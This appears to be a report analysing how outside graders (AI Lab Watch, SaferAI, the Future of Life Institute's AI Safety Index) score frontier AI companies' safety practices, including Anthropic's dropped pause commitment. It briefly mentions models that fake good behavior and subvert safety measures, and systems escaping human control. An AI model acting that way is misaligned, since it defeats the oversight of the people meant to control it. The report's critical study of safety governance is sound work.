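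Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 to work on the policy, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs, and he wished the original had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the required protections ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. He thought that doing this alone would make Anthropic look deluded and encourage its rivals. He denied that high risk from current models had prompted the revision, and said its main purpose was to correct design flaws. Still, by his own account, Anthropic gave up the commitment when it saw a reasonable chance that keeping it would soon require such a pause or slowdown.

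In their reports on the July 2026 AI Safety Index, Axios and *Here & Now* described companies in general, not just Anthropic, as retreating from their safety pledges.

### Who had judged the policies well?

In 2023 Christiano named four things he especially valued in Anthropic's policy: specific test results that would trigger level 3, a clear security goal for that level, a duty to define level 4 before scaling past level 3, and early guidance on what level 4 would require. According to the change log in Anthropic's 2026 policy, the company replaced the fixed tests in October 2024 with a broader argument that a model is far from the threshold, dropped the duty to define the next level in March 2025, and in May 2025 stopped requiring level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Version 3.0 turned much of what remained of level 4 into recommendations for the industry. Some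 of these changes may be improvements, since fixed tests go out of date. But someone who had praised the policy for those four features would have had to withdraw most of that praise even before Anthropic dropped the pause commitment.

Christiano had also noticed the weak point, that Anthropic could change the policy with its board's approval, and he wrote that effective independent oversight would be better. Campos had asked for an example, from any industry, of voluntary safety rules becoming substantially stricter within five years. The commenter who wanted "scaling" out of the title had warned that companies would reinterpret their promises when it really counted. That commenter had also asked for separate policies for a company acting alone and for an agreement among companies, which is roughly the structure of version 3.0. All three found these things by reading closely, so the episode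 is less a reason to stop judging details than a reason to withhold credit for a promise until keeping it has required the company to give something up.

The defenders can also point to results. Karnofsky believes that without something like the RSP, Anthropic would have left its models easier to misuse for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first one. Williams and Freund write that such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky conceded that regulation had not come close to requiring pauses. A commenter objected that under the EU's code of practice, companies are already supposed to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Christiano's forecast about regulation has come only partly true, because the company still makes that judgment.

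People who had refused to praise RSPs had no praise to retract. One former supporter told a longtime critic in the same discussion that the critic's view of RSPs had "aged better than mine". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. But those who had refused to praise RSPs had not obtained a halt either. Karnofsky argued that the lack of political will counted even more against the campaign for an immediate pause than against RSPs. The critic replied that he had never expected much support by this date, and that people worried about AI had worked on the wrong plan.

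He guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and money had gone into tests and the commitments built on them. A METR employee replied that few of its staff had left full-time technical safety work to join it, and the two then argued about specific people. Neither could show what the same people would have achieved by campaigning for a pause.

Some accounts suggest that the policy won Anthropic trust. The same critic said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, often when he complained that Anthropic was pushing capabilities forward. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in such accounts, but was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had relied on it.

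## AI Lab Watch and SaferAI: scores that measure distance from what is needed

In 2023 Siméon Campos complained that responsible scaling policies gave too optimistic a picture. A year later his nonprofit, SaferAI, was rating AI companies. Zach Stein-Perlman had started his own scorecard, AI Lab Watch, a few months earlier. Both men wrote down what a company ought to do and scored how much of it each company did or promised, with 100% for a company that did all of it. They were trying to avoid grading companies relative to each other. In July 2025 the highest score on either scale was 35%.

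### What AI Lab Watch asked of companies

In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described the site as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". He collected actions that would make frontier AI safer and judged the companies by them. In May 2025 he replaced all the site's content. The redesigned AI Lab Watch (2025) sorted its criteria into seven categories, weighted by their current importance for safety and by how informative their criteria were. Visitors could click on a score to see its basis.

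Each category opened with a statement of what companies should do. Under extreme security, for example, they should prepare to protect their model weights and code from the world's most capable hacking organizations, and be ready by the time AI massively speeds up research. The category on scheming concerns models that fake good behavior and subvert safety measures to gain power. The three highest-scoring companies had these marks in July 2025:

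| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
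| **Weighted score** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** |

Meta had 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and the Chinese company DeepSeek 1%.

Anthropic ranked first with an overall score of 27, but it was still far from what Stein-Perlman thinks necessary. Most of its score came from risk assessment, which contributed about 12 points after weighting, and safety research, which contributed nearly 10. The three categories about preventing harm, which cover scheming, misuse and theft of the model, are worth 45 points. Anthropic earned between two and three of those points, and DeepMind earned slightly more. Anthropic came first because it did more to look for dangers and publish research on them. By Stein-Perlman's criteria, it had hardly begun to build the defenses that more capable models would need.

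### Numbers their author distrusted

When Stein-Perlman announced the redesign, one reader called percentages based on guesswork silly and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Nobody in the thread answered. A score of 27% means that one person awarded 27% of the available points. It doesn't mean that 27% of the work is done, since the remaining actions may be much harder than the first ones. On the AI Lab Watch site, Stein-Perlman warned that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" and that the scores and weights were largely judgment calls.

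Another commenter, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, asked why there were so many numbers if their author didn't feel great about them. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than nothing, and that he knew of no good way to play them down while keeping their value. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped readers see where to look, usually where companies differed most or where a score was unusually high or low.

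The weights matter little at the top. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would get 26%, DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. But the marks within the categories were also Stein-Perlman's judgments, and changing those could change the order.

Readers of the first version, in 2024, had raised objections that better arithmetic could not resolve. One came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that was co-sponsoring an AI safety bill in California. This critic thought the site was presented as a guide to extreme risks in general but was mostly about AI systems that escape human control. A company got twice as many points for having someone work on a favored method of supervising advanced AI as for red teaming, which outsiders can assess. The critic also thought the security scores were backward, because large technology companies have had years to learn how to protect their assets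 and Anthropic and OpenAI have not. The critic concluded that the scorecard was too "quirky" to create social pressure.

Stein-Perlman called the feedback very helpful, though he disputed some of the facts. He conceded that the site contradicted itself about companies that release their model weights. The redesigned site still emphasized loss of control, giving scheming almost twice as much weight as misuse, but by then the page openly stated that its author feared an existential catastrophe. Both parties wanted companies to do far more about catastrophic risk, yet they disagreed on what a good company would do. Such disagreement limits any absolute standard in this field, because a percentage can measure how far a company is from meeting one person's list, but readers who reject the list have no reason to accept the score.

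The same critic objected to the word "lab" because it suggests a small research project rather than a corporation worth billions. This resembles the complaint about "responsible" in responsible scaling. Stein-Perlman had some sympathy with the objection to "lab", and the 2025 scorecard used the term "AI companies", although the site kept its name. The critic also wanted to score how companies behave toward legislation, which might distinguish them more clearly than their internal practices do. Stein-Perlman added a page on policy advocacy in July 2024, but the redesigned scorecard had no category for it.

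A different reader asked whether scoring companies on their activities hid their incentives. The reader wrote that the site made OpenAI and Anthropic look like the least bad options, while their position in the industry was really bad for safety. For Google, AI is one source of revenue among many, and DeepMind's staff hold stock in the parent company, so their earnings depend less on AI. Incentives are hard to score, but they may be a better guide to what a company will do under pressure. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pause commitment in 2026, and a table of its practices in 2025 did not indicate that it would. But DeepMind loosened its own framework in 2025 despite Google's other income, as SaferAI's researchers later documented.

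Stein-Perlman's verdicts in prose were harder to mistake for praise. In his newsletter, also called *AI Lab Watch*, he judged OpenAI's rewritten framework "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". Anyone who wanted to quote only the improvement would have to cut the phrase short. In July 2024 he wrote in the newsletter that many people who worry about extinction work at AI companies, some in the hope of "boosting a relatively responsible lab". This hints that relative reputation attracts staff, which supports the fear that good relative marks help a company recruit, but he didn't claim that any of these people had chosen an employer from a scorecard.

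His last two posts date from September 2025. According to Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, a directory entry for the newsletter, he called xAI's new safety framework "dreadful" in one and said in the other that all US frontier companies opposed strong regulation to varying degrees. He didn't announce in either post that he was stopping, but the entry showed nothing newer nine months later. SaferAI's researchers were still citing the site's marks for DeepMind and Meta in March 2026.

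### SaferAI turns a complaint into 65 criteria

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, used a scale from 0 to 5 and gave each company a verbal label. TIME's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reported that xAI got 0, that Meta and Mistral were "very weak", and that OpenAI and DeepMind were "weak". Anthropic led the six companies with 2.2, a "moderate" score. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reserved "strong" for grades above 4 and said every company was still far from it. These labels help show what a percentage means, because a company that boasts of first place has to explain why its label was only "moderate". In July 2025 SaferAI rated no company better than "weak". MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reported that Anthropic had the highest marks, with "just 35 percent", and called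 all the frameworks wholly inadequate.

The method paper by Stelling and colleagues, revised in March 2026, divides risk management into four parts of equal weight.

- Risk identification covers known dangers, the search for unknown ones, and the paths by which a danger could turn into harm.
- Risk analysis starts from a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. The company then sets pairs of thresholds: if a model becomes this dangerous, protection must be at least this strong.
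- Risk treatment means the protections themselves, including security, safeguards against misuse and measures against loss of control.
- Risk governance concerns who decides, who may challenge the decision, and who checks afterward.

A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% on one it handles in an exemplary way, with five steps in between. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will". One researcher scored the first three parts, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency.

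| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Median of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 26% | 32% | 17% | 23% | 22% | 16% |
| Analysis | 21% | 28% | 18% | 27% | 21% | 17% |
| Treatment | 41% | 38% | 24% | 20% | 27% | 21% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 38% | 15% | 11% | 20% |
| **Overall** | **34%** | **33%** | **24%** | **21%** | **20%** | **18%** |

A single point separates Anthropic and OpenAI at the top of the ranking, but some of the paper's scores are inconsistent by more than that. Its tables give G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, 38% for governance, while its discussion gives 42%. OpenAI's governance score likewise appears as both 35% and 39%. These discrepancies make it very uncertain which of the two companies leads, but the finding that both are far from 100% is much more reliable.

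The revised paper also gives a score of 51% to a hypothetical company that copied every best provision, which is probably too low. For risk analysis, this company gets 28%, the same as OpenAI, even though other companies scored higher than OpenAI on several of the risk analysis criteria. On the security required at each level of danger, for example, G42 scored 90% and OpenAI 10%.

Two of Campos's complaints from 2023 reappear among the criteria, and companies score especially low on both. Eight of the twelve companies score 0% on looking for unforeseen risks, and the other four score 10%. No company reaches 25% on saying how much risk it accepts.

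An average can hide failures like these. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a data sheet for the AI Safety Index, uses nearly the same numbered criteria and shows how they are weighted. The search for unknown risks makes up a fifth of the risk identification score, which makes up a quarter of the total. With those weights, a company that never looked for unknown risks would lose only 5 points out of 100.

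The scores also depend on which documents SaferAI counts. In 2024 it counted all public documents, but since then it has counted only the frameworks, to avoid favoring companies that publish a lot. Meta's rise from 14% to 22% between the first two rounds may therefore be partly due to the new method. The change hurt DeepMind, which Campos credited with good safety research but few solid commitments. SaferAI now places Meta a point above DeepMind, whereas Stein-Perlman, who counted research, gave DeepMind four times Meta's score.

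G42 placed third, but SaferAI helped write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in footnotes. A skeptic can check the published reasoning behind G42's marks, but an organization that advises a company and then grades it has a stake in the result. Abolitionists who suspect graders of becoming part of the industry can point to this case. Such scores also call for caution because, as the paper suggests, companies behind the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish since they face less pressure to carry them out.

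### What full marks would prove

A company could get 100% from SaferAI and still be dangerous. Stelling and colleagues say they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company that set its danger thresholds far too high could therefore score well for having thresholds. SaferAI also asks companies to state clearly the maximum risk they will accept, ideally with a probability and a severity. A company that wrote "we accept a 5% chance of human extinction" would meet that request better than any of the twelve companies do now. It would probably lose points on the neighboring criteria, which cover outside guidance and reasons for departing from industry norms, but no criterion described in the paper sets a maximum acceptable risk.

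The standard itself may also be too low. SaferAI wrote of the framework behind its criteria that "we didn't make the risk management framework fully adequate yet", because it wanted to keep the framework readable for people in AI. A company that followed it perfectly might therefore still manage risk inadequately.

*A grading rubric for AI safety frameworks* (2024), by Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, instead uses only seven broad criteria, such as robustness, each graded from A to F. It does not grade any company. Stelling and colleagues object that a word like "robustness" leaves open which practices would satisfy it, so companies can't tell what to fix. They solve that problem with 65 criteria of their own, and expect a framework that scores well on these to do well on broader rubrics too.

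Nobody has tested that expectation, and the paper's admission about quality gives a reason to doubt it. A framework could describe every process on the list and still not be robust, because its thresholds were wrong or its auditors weak. A grader who asks directly about robustness has to consider that possibility, but the resulting judgment is harder for others to check. The rubric also allows someone to grade a single framework without ranking it against others, so an abolitionist who objects to ranking but not to failing grades might prefer it.

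DeepMind's scores show how much the choice of standard matters. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave the company 75% in 2023 for following the UK government's list of good practices. AI Lab Watch gave it 21% and SaferAI 20%. DeepMind's practices changed between the assessments, but most of the difference surely comes from what each grader asked for. All three graders scored companies against fixed criteria rather than against each other, but a company looking for a flattering number could still quote the first score and ignore the others.

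### No score at which a company must stop

Neither AI Lab Watch nor SaferAI says what score would entitle a company to continue. When Stein-Perlman writes about what companies should do, he assumes they will continue to exist. He says, for instance, that they should prepare to deploy "potentially scheming models safely" if they can't reliably prevent scheming. An abolitionist would say that a company in that position should not have built the models and should not deploy them.

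SaferAI comes closer, with a criterion on halting development when protections fall short. The top score on it is 50%, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, although their commitments were very different. Anthropic, in the 2025 policy that SaferAI assessed, committed to pausing the training of more capable models. OpenAI committed to halting further development at its critical thresholds. Meta would stop only if a model "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe, which depends on what other systems can already do. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. An abolitionist would care more about the difference between "will" and "may" here than anywhere else in the document, but the equal scores don't reflect it. Anthropic's 34% also predates February 2026, when it dropped its pause commitment.

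Some frameworks contain clauses that let a company set its safety standard by what competitors do instead of by an absolute standard. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had equally dangerous models without equivalent protection. DeepMind's latest framework lets it justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk competitors already pose. SaferAI marks such clauses down because each company that weakens its safeguards makes it easier for the others to do the same, which is also the fault critics find in the idea of a least bad lab.

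Campos told TIME that the ratings would "fill a hole" for as long as governments did no assessments of their own. SaferAI borrowed a great deal from the nuclear industry, including the demand that a company state its own limit, but left out the limit that a nuclear regulator imposes. A regulator would have to set that limit for AI companies.

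## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index: grades from an organization that wants a halt

*It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Max Tegmark wants such a regulator, which he calls "an FDA for AI" after the US agency that approves medicines. Companies would have to convince experts that a model is safe before they could sell it.

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, has also campaigned for a halt. In a March 2023 open letter, it asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the companies would not agree, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading company paused, but Tegmark considered the letter a success because it had helped make alarm about AI respectable. In October 2025 the institute gathered signatures for a statement against developing superintelligence,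 meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. The signers ranged from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump.

The letter would have paused all frontier development, while the statement would stop only work on superintelligence, though possibly forever. A company could sign the statement and keep building frontier models that fall short of superintelligence. So a person who supports only the statement is not quite an abolitionist, and can more easily explain why the companies' present practices deserve a grade. But many of the companies say they are working toward superintelligence, which makes that work hard to separate from their other frontier development.

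The Future of Life Institute began grading companies in December 2024, between the two campaigns. Its home page lists the AI Safety Index under policy and research, and campaigns such as *Protect What's Human* under communications, but Tegmark speaks for both the index and the campaigns.

### What Tegmark says the grades are for

Tegmark says he wants to give companies a reason to improve. When the first edition came out, he told IEEE Spectrum that its purpose was "not to shame anybody", according to a forum thread, *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. He hoped executives would react to the Index as universities react to the U.S. News & World Report rankings, which they may dislike but try to climb. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute similarly said that it makes safety practices visible and comparable to create "reputational pressure to meet higher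 standards", because competition may reward profit over safety.

The university comparison helps the institute's critics. A university that falls in the rankings tries to rise again, and nobody treats its rank as a reason to close it. Executives who read the Index the same way would take it as advice on how to run a frontier AI company.

Tegmark also uses the grades as evidence for regulation. In a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the July 2025 edition, he said they "reveal that self-regulation simply isn't working", and that the only solution was legally binding standards like those for medicine, food and airplanes.

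These two uses of the grades conflict. Rising grades would suggest that reputational pressure works but weaken the case for a law, while grades that stayed low would do the reverse. Tegmark could claim success either way, unless he said beforehand which practices reputation can change. Concern for its reputation would most plausibly lead a company to publish a policy or run another test, but not to stop building frontier models.

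Tegmark seems to believe something like this. He told Krishan that people inside the companies "feel really trapped in this race", that a company that stopped completely would lose to its competitors, and that only standards binding on everyone could work. A commenter on Madhav's summary of Tegmark's case for halting AI development quotes him as calling the competition "a suicide race", not an arms race. If he is right, telling one company to stop does little good, and it is reasonable to grade that company while campaigning for a rule that binds all of them.

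Tegmark's description of the race is also close to the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause commitment. The institute's reviewers, however, want companies to honor the promise to pause whatever their competitors do. Tegmark can agree with them, since a promise may bind even when it is hard to keep, but his description gives companies an excuse that the reviewers reject.

The idea of an FDA for AI is the closest link between the institute's grades and its call for a halt. If companies had to prove safety first and none could, the agency would refuse every application, which would amount to a ban. In 2024 comments published by the Future of Life Institute, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has served on all four panels, said that the current way of building AI might never support the necessary guarantees, in which case "it's really a dead end".

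But a medicines agency regulates sales, and a superintelligent system could escape control before anyone sold it. The July 2026 reviewers touch on this problem. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after a period of broad use inside the company. An agency that inspected models just before sale would have missed that period too, so Tegmark's regulator would also need power over development.

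### From evidence to grade

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute chose companies that had released the most capable models, or had done so before and were still investing in new frontier systems. It consulted a public leaderboard and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research".

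The institute's staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. They used company documents, research papers, news reports, standard safety tests and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. They could not verify what companies said about themselves and assumed official reports were truthful, which the institute calls a significant limitation.

Seven outside reviewers received this evidence, sorted into six domains, along with grading scales that set absolute standards. Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew. The evidence within a domain had no fixed weights, so one reviewer could treat a company's published strategy for existential risk as decisive while another looked mostly at its research.

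The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the US university scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains with equal weight. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't tell whether a D+ reflects agreement or a split between Cs and Fs, or whether higher grades from other reviewers offset the Fs of a reviewer who, like Soares, would fail every company.

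| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | **C+ (2.66)** |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | **C (2.28)** |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | **C (2.01)** |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | **D+ (1.32)** |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | **D- (0.88)** |
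| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | **D- (0.87)** |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | **F (0.65)** |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | **F (0.47)** |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | **F (0.33)** |

The institute's text differs from this table in two places. The institute writes that no company scored above a C- for existential safety. This is true, but it suggests that some company earned a C-, when the highest grade in the table is a D+. Krishan repeated the claim. The text also gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but the table's C is probably correct, because a C+ starts at 2.3 and the institute rounds down.

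Of the index's indicators, the one for endorsing the superintelligence statement is the most directly related to whether anyone should build such a system. Yet the institute put it under information sharing, next to an indicator for answering the institute's own survey, rather than under existential safety. Reviewers are free to ignore it, but if they gave it much weight, a company could complain that it had lost marks for refusing to join a campaign.

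The institute's choice of indicators creates a less obvious problem. It based them on what companies disclose and concentrated on areas where it could find meaningful differences between companies. This makes the comparison informative, but it also makes the standard less absolute and more relative, because it tends to leave out requirements that every company fails equally. The institute doesn't follow this preference strictly, since six of the nine companies get the same F for existential safety.

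### Four editions

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) was the first edition and covered six companies. The institute has since added DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, one per edition.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | 2.13 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
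| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

All five of these companies scored higher in the second edition than in the first, but the institute had also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and changed part of the panel. Anthropic rose from D+ to A- for transparency and from C+ to A- for governance, but fell from D+ to D for existential safety. No one can tell how much of the companies' gain came from better conduct rather than the new method.

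OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's scores rose again in December 2025 and fell slightly in July 2026, while Anthropic's score has barely changed since the second edition. Its last three scores differ by 0.03, which is too little to be meaningful when the indicators and reviewers keep changing. However, the company's behavior changed considerably while its scores held steady, and some of those changes were for the worse.

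In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for not training on its users' data and for running the only human-participant trials on biological risk, which test how much a model helps people do harm. By December, the institute reported that Anthropic had included no such trial in its latest risk assessment and had begun to train on users' conversations by default. Anthropic's grade for current harms, the domain that covers privacy, fell from B- to C+, while its grade for risk assessment rose from C+ to B and its overall score rose by 0.03. In July 2026 no company had run such a trial on the flagship model that the reviewers assessed.

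The grades for safety frameworks are harder for the institute to explain. In February 2026, between the third and fourth editions, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. One reviewer wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. Meta's rose from D+ to C-, although reviewers found that the company had also backed away from promises to pause. Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C.

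Anthropic's framework had improved in other ways. The reviewers judged it the most detailed and gave the company credit for outside reviews of its risk reports. Anthropic might have received an even higher grade if it had kept the promise. But an abolitionist who cares mainly about that promise will notice that the company withdrew it and got a better grade in the domain that covers such promises.

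In 2026 the institute added indicators for serious safety incidents and for military use of AI. The reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic was the only company whose military work they discussed explicitly, so they were hardly favoring it. Its grade for current harms still rose back from C+ to B-, partly because it did well on standard safety tests and refused to support domestic surveillance.

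The best evidence that the Index changes anything concerns whistleblowing. In July 2025 the institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. A year later Anthropic had published its policy, and Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some details of theirs. Tegmark told Kulp that Google's new openness was an example of progress. Nobody has shown that the Index caused these changes, though they were in line with the institute's advice. OpenAI had published its own policy only after reporters exposed restrictive clauses in it.

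Companies have not followed the institute's other advice. The institute asked for measurable danger thresholds in December 2025 and had to ask again in July 2026. It also asked all the companies for plans to control the systems they hope to build, and the reviewers still see no credible plan. Even participation in the survey, which Tegmark points to as a sign of influence, went from five of eight companies in December 2025 to five of nine in July 2026, as Meta joined and xAI dropped out. Answering also counts in a company's favor, which gives companies a reason to participate that has nothing to do with safety.

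Judging by this record, comparing companies has led them to disclose some information but not to restrain themselves. That supports the division between reputation and law, and gives Tegmark a better argument for binding rules than the low grades alone do.

### Working the average

Anthropic's C+ depends on averaging a near-failure with much better grades. Its six letters in July 2026, in the order of the table, convert to

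(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55.

Anthropic's published overall score is 2.66, but its six domain letters average 2.55. Rounding can explain the gap. The institute averages exact domain scores but prints only letters for the domains. It evidently rounds letters down, since Anthropic got a C+ (2.3) overall even though 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7). An exact score can be up to 0.4 points above its printed letter, so the six letters fit any average from 2.55 to just under 2.90.

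Anthropic's overall grade would still have been a C+ if it had done no work on keeping very capable systems under human control and the reviewers had given it zero for existential safety. Its average of 2.66 across six domains comes from a total of 15.96 points, and its D+ in existential safety accounts for at least 1.3 but less than 1.7 of them. Without those points, the average would be between 2.38 and 2.44, which is a C+. Using the printed letter grades instead gives 2.33, also a C+.

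A company with a zero for existential safety and an A+ in the other five domains would average 3.58, a B+. If Anthropic earned an A for existential safety, its overall score would rise by only about 0.4 points, to a B. A company gains as much by raising its transparency grade from D+ to A-, as Anthropic did between the first two editions.

A different rule would cap each company's overall grade at its grade in its weakest domain. The table below compares the published overall grades with those under such a cap.

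| Edition | Anthropic, published | Anthropic, capped | OpenAI, published | OpenAI, capped | Google DeepMind, published | Google DeepMind, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | C | D+ | D+ | D- | D+ | D- |
| July 2025 | C+ | D | C | F | C- | D- |
| December 2025 | C+ | D | C+ | D | C | D |
| July 2026 | C+ | D+ | C | D+ | C | D |

Every other company would get an F in every edition, which in July 2026 would mean six failing grades instead of three. Anthropic would have no lead to advertise, since it would share first place with OpenAI at D+. In December 2025, the top three would all have had a D. Anthropic's published score rose by half a point over the four editions, but its capped grade would be the same in the last edition as in the first.

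Tegmark's favorite comparison supports a cap. He complained to Kulp that American law regulates AI less than sandwiches, since a sandwich shop can't open until a health inspector has checked its kitchen for rats. An inspector who found rats would not let clean windows offset them. Likewise, anyone who believes that loss of control could kill everyone should doubt that a good whistleblowing policy makes up for that risk.

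The average has advantages too, at least for reformists. Under a cap, Meta would have received an F in both December 2025 and July 2026, with no visible credit for its new safety framework or risk assessments. Harms that have already happened, such as suicides that families blame on chatbots, would hardly affect the overall grade. The cap would also let the domain that rests on the most contested judgments determine the grade, and for the highest-scoring companies that is usually existential safety. Mistral, whose leaders play down existential risks, would then have a stronger case that the grade measures agreement with the panel.

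The institute could print each company's overall grade alongside its grade in its weakest subject. Readers would see how the companies differ, and that none scores above a D+ in its weakest subject.

### What the reviewers think of the companies' plans

The reviewers' comments are much harsher than a C+ suggests. In 2024 David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who has been on every panel, called it horrifying that companies whose leaders predict that AI could end humanity "have no strategy to avert such a fate". In July 2025 one reviewer wrote that "none of the companies has anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for keeping human-level AI safe and controllable.

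A year later, the reviewers found that even the three leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy". These companies ranked above the rest because they had done more relevant research and supported more outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". Several said Anthropic and OpenAI were racing toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and risking an irreversible loss of control.

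Some reviewers doubted that the companies' methods could work even if carried out well. Much safety research examines a model's internal workings in the hope of catching dangerous intentions. One reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention", and that this research leaves out the setting in which people use the model. Another argued that teaching models to do what people want is not enough, because some of the largest harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, may come from models that go along with users too readily.

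The Future of Life Institute published comments from Russell and Krueger with the July 2026 edition. Russell said companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Krueger called the lack of progress toward credible plans scandalous. He welcomed chief executives' recent gestures toward a coordinated pause, but said they still weren't telling people how urgent the risk was.

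People who hold these views could have given every company an F for existential safety. Krueger and Russell may have done so if they graded that domain, but individual grades are secret. The highest grade, a D+, seems to have been given for effort and research output. The comments address whether that effort is enough, and "entirely inadequate" sounds like a failing grade by that measure.

### The charge that the Index endorses the race

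The reviewers' comments give little support to the abolitionist claim that the Index treats the race as acceptable, but the way the institute presents them gives more. In a press release for the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) contrasted "top performers" with "stragglers", though none of the top performers had more than a D for existential safety. On its website, the institute also presents its advice as ways for companies to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". Its first recommendation for Anthropic in July 2026 is to reverse the company's retreat on pausing. If the institute means this seriously, the effort would be far from modest, because Anthropic might have to stop work for years.

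The institute's advice to companies has become more demanding, a change the scores alone don't show. In July 2025 it asked all companies to publish a first plan, "however imperfect", for controlling the human-level or superhuman AI they intended to build. An abolitionist would object that nobody should build such a system on an imperfect plan. In December the institute asked companies either to present a credible plan or to make clear that they did not intend to pursue such systems. By July 2026 the panel said the promise to pause should be "a genuine and unilateral red line".

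Another objection is that companies will try to raise their grades instead of reducing the danger. In the forum thread about the first edition, one poster wondered whether developers would use the institute's data to make their models do better on the Index. That could happen most easily with the standard safety tests, which count toward the grade for current harms. The institute admits that the results of those tests probably understate the harm.

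Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who served on the first panel, defended such evaluations as "an essential step in holding firms accountable for their safety commitments" and said they can encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches. This is a reformist's answer, and an abolitionist may reply that companies with more responsible approaches are still in the race.

A better answer the institute can give abolitionists is that its index is hard to call an endorsement of the race. No company has ever scored above a C+, the reviewers have called for binding rules and pauses, and anyone who reads past the first page will find a sustained argument that the companies are not fit to build what they say they are building. The objection is stronger against the scoring, which lets a company withdraw its most important promise without a visible penalty.

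The rules for choosing companies create a different problem, because a company qualifies only by building frontier systems or continuing to invest in them. If a company took the institute's advice of December 2025, renounced superintelligence and then gave up frontier development altogether, it would be left out of the Index instead of receiving the first A.

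## How reporters, buyers, companies and lawmakers use the scores

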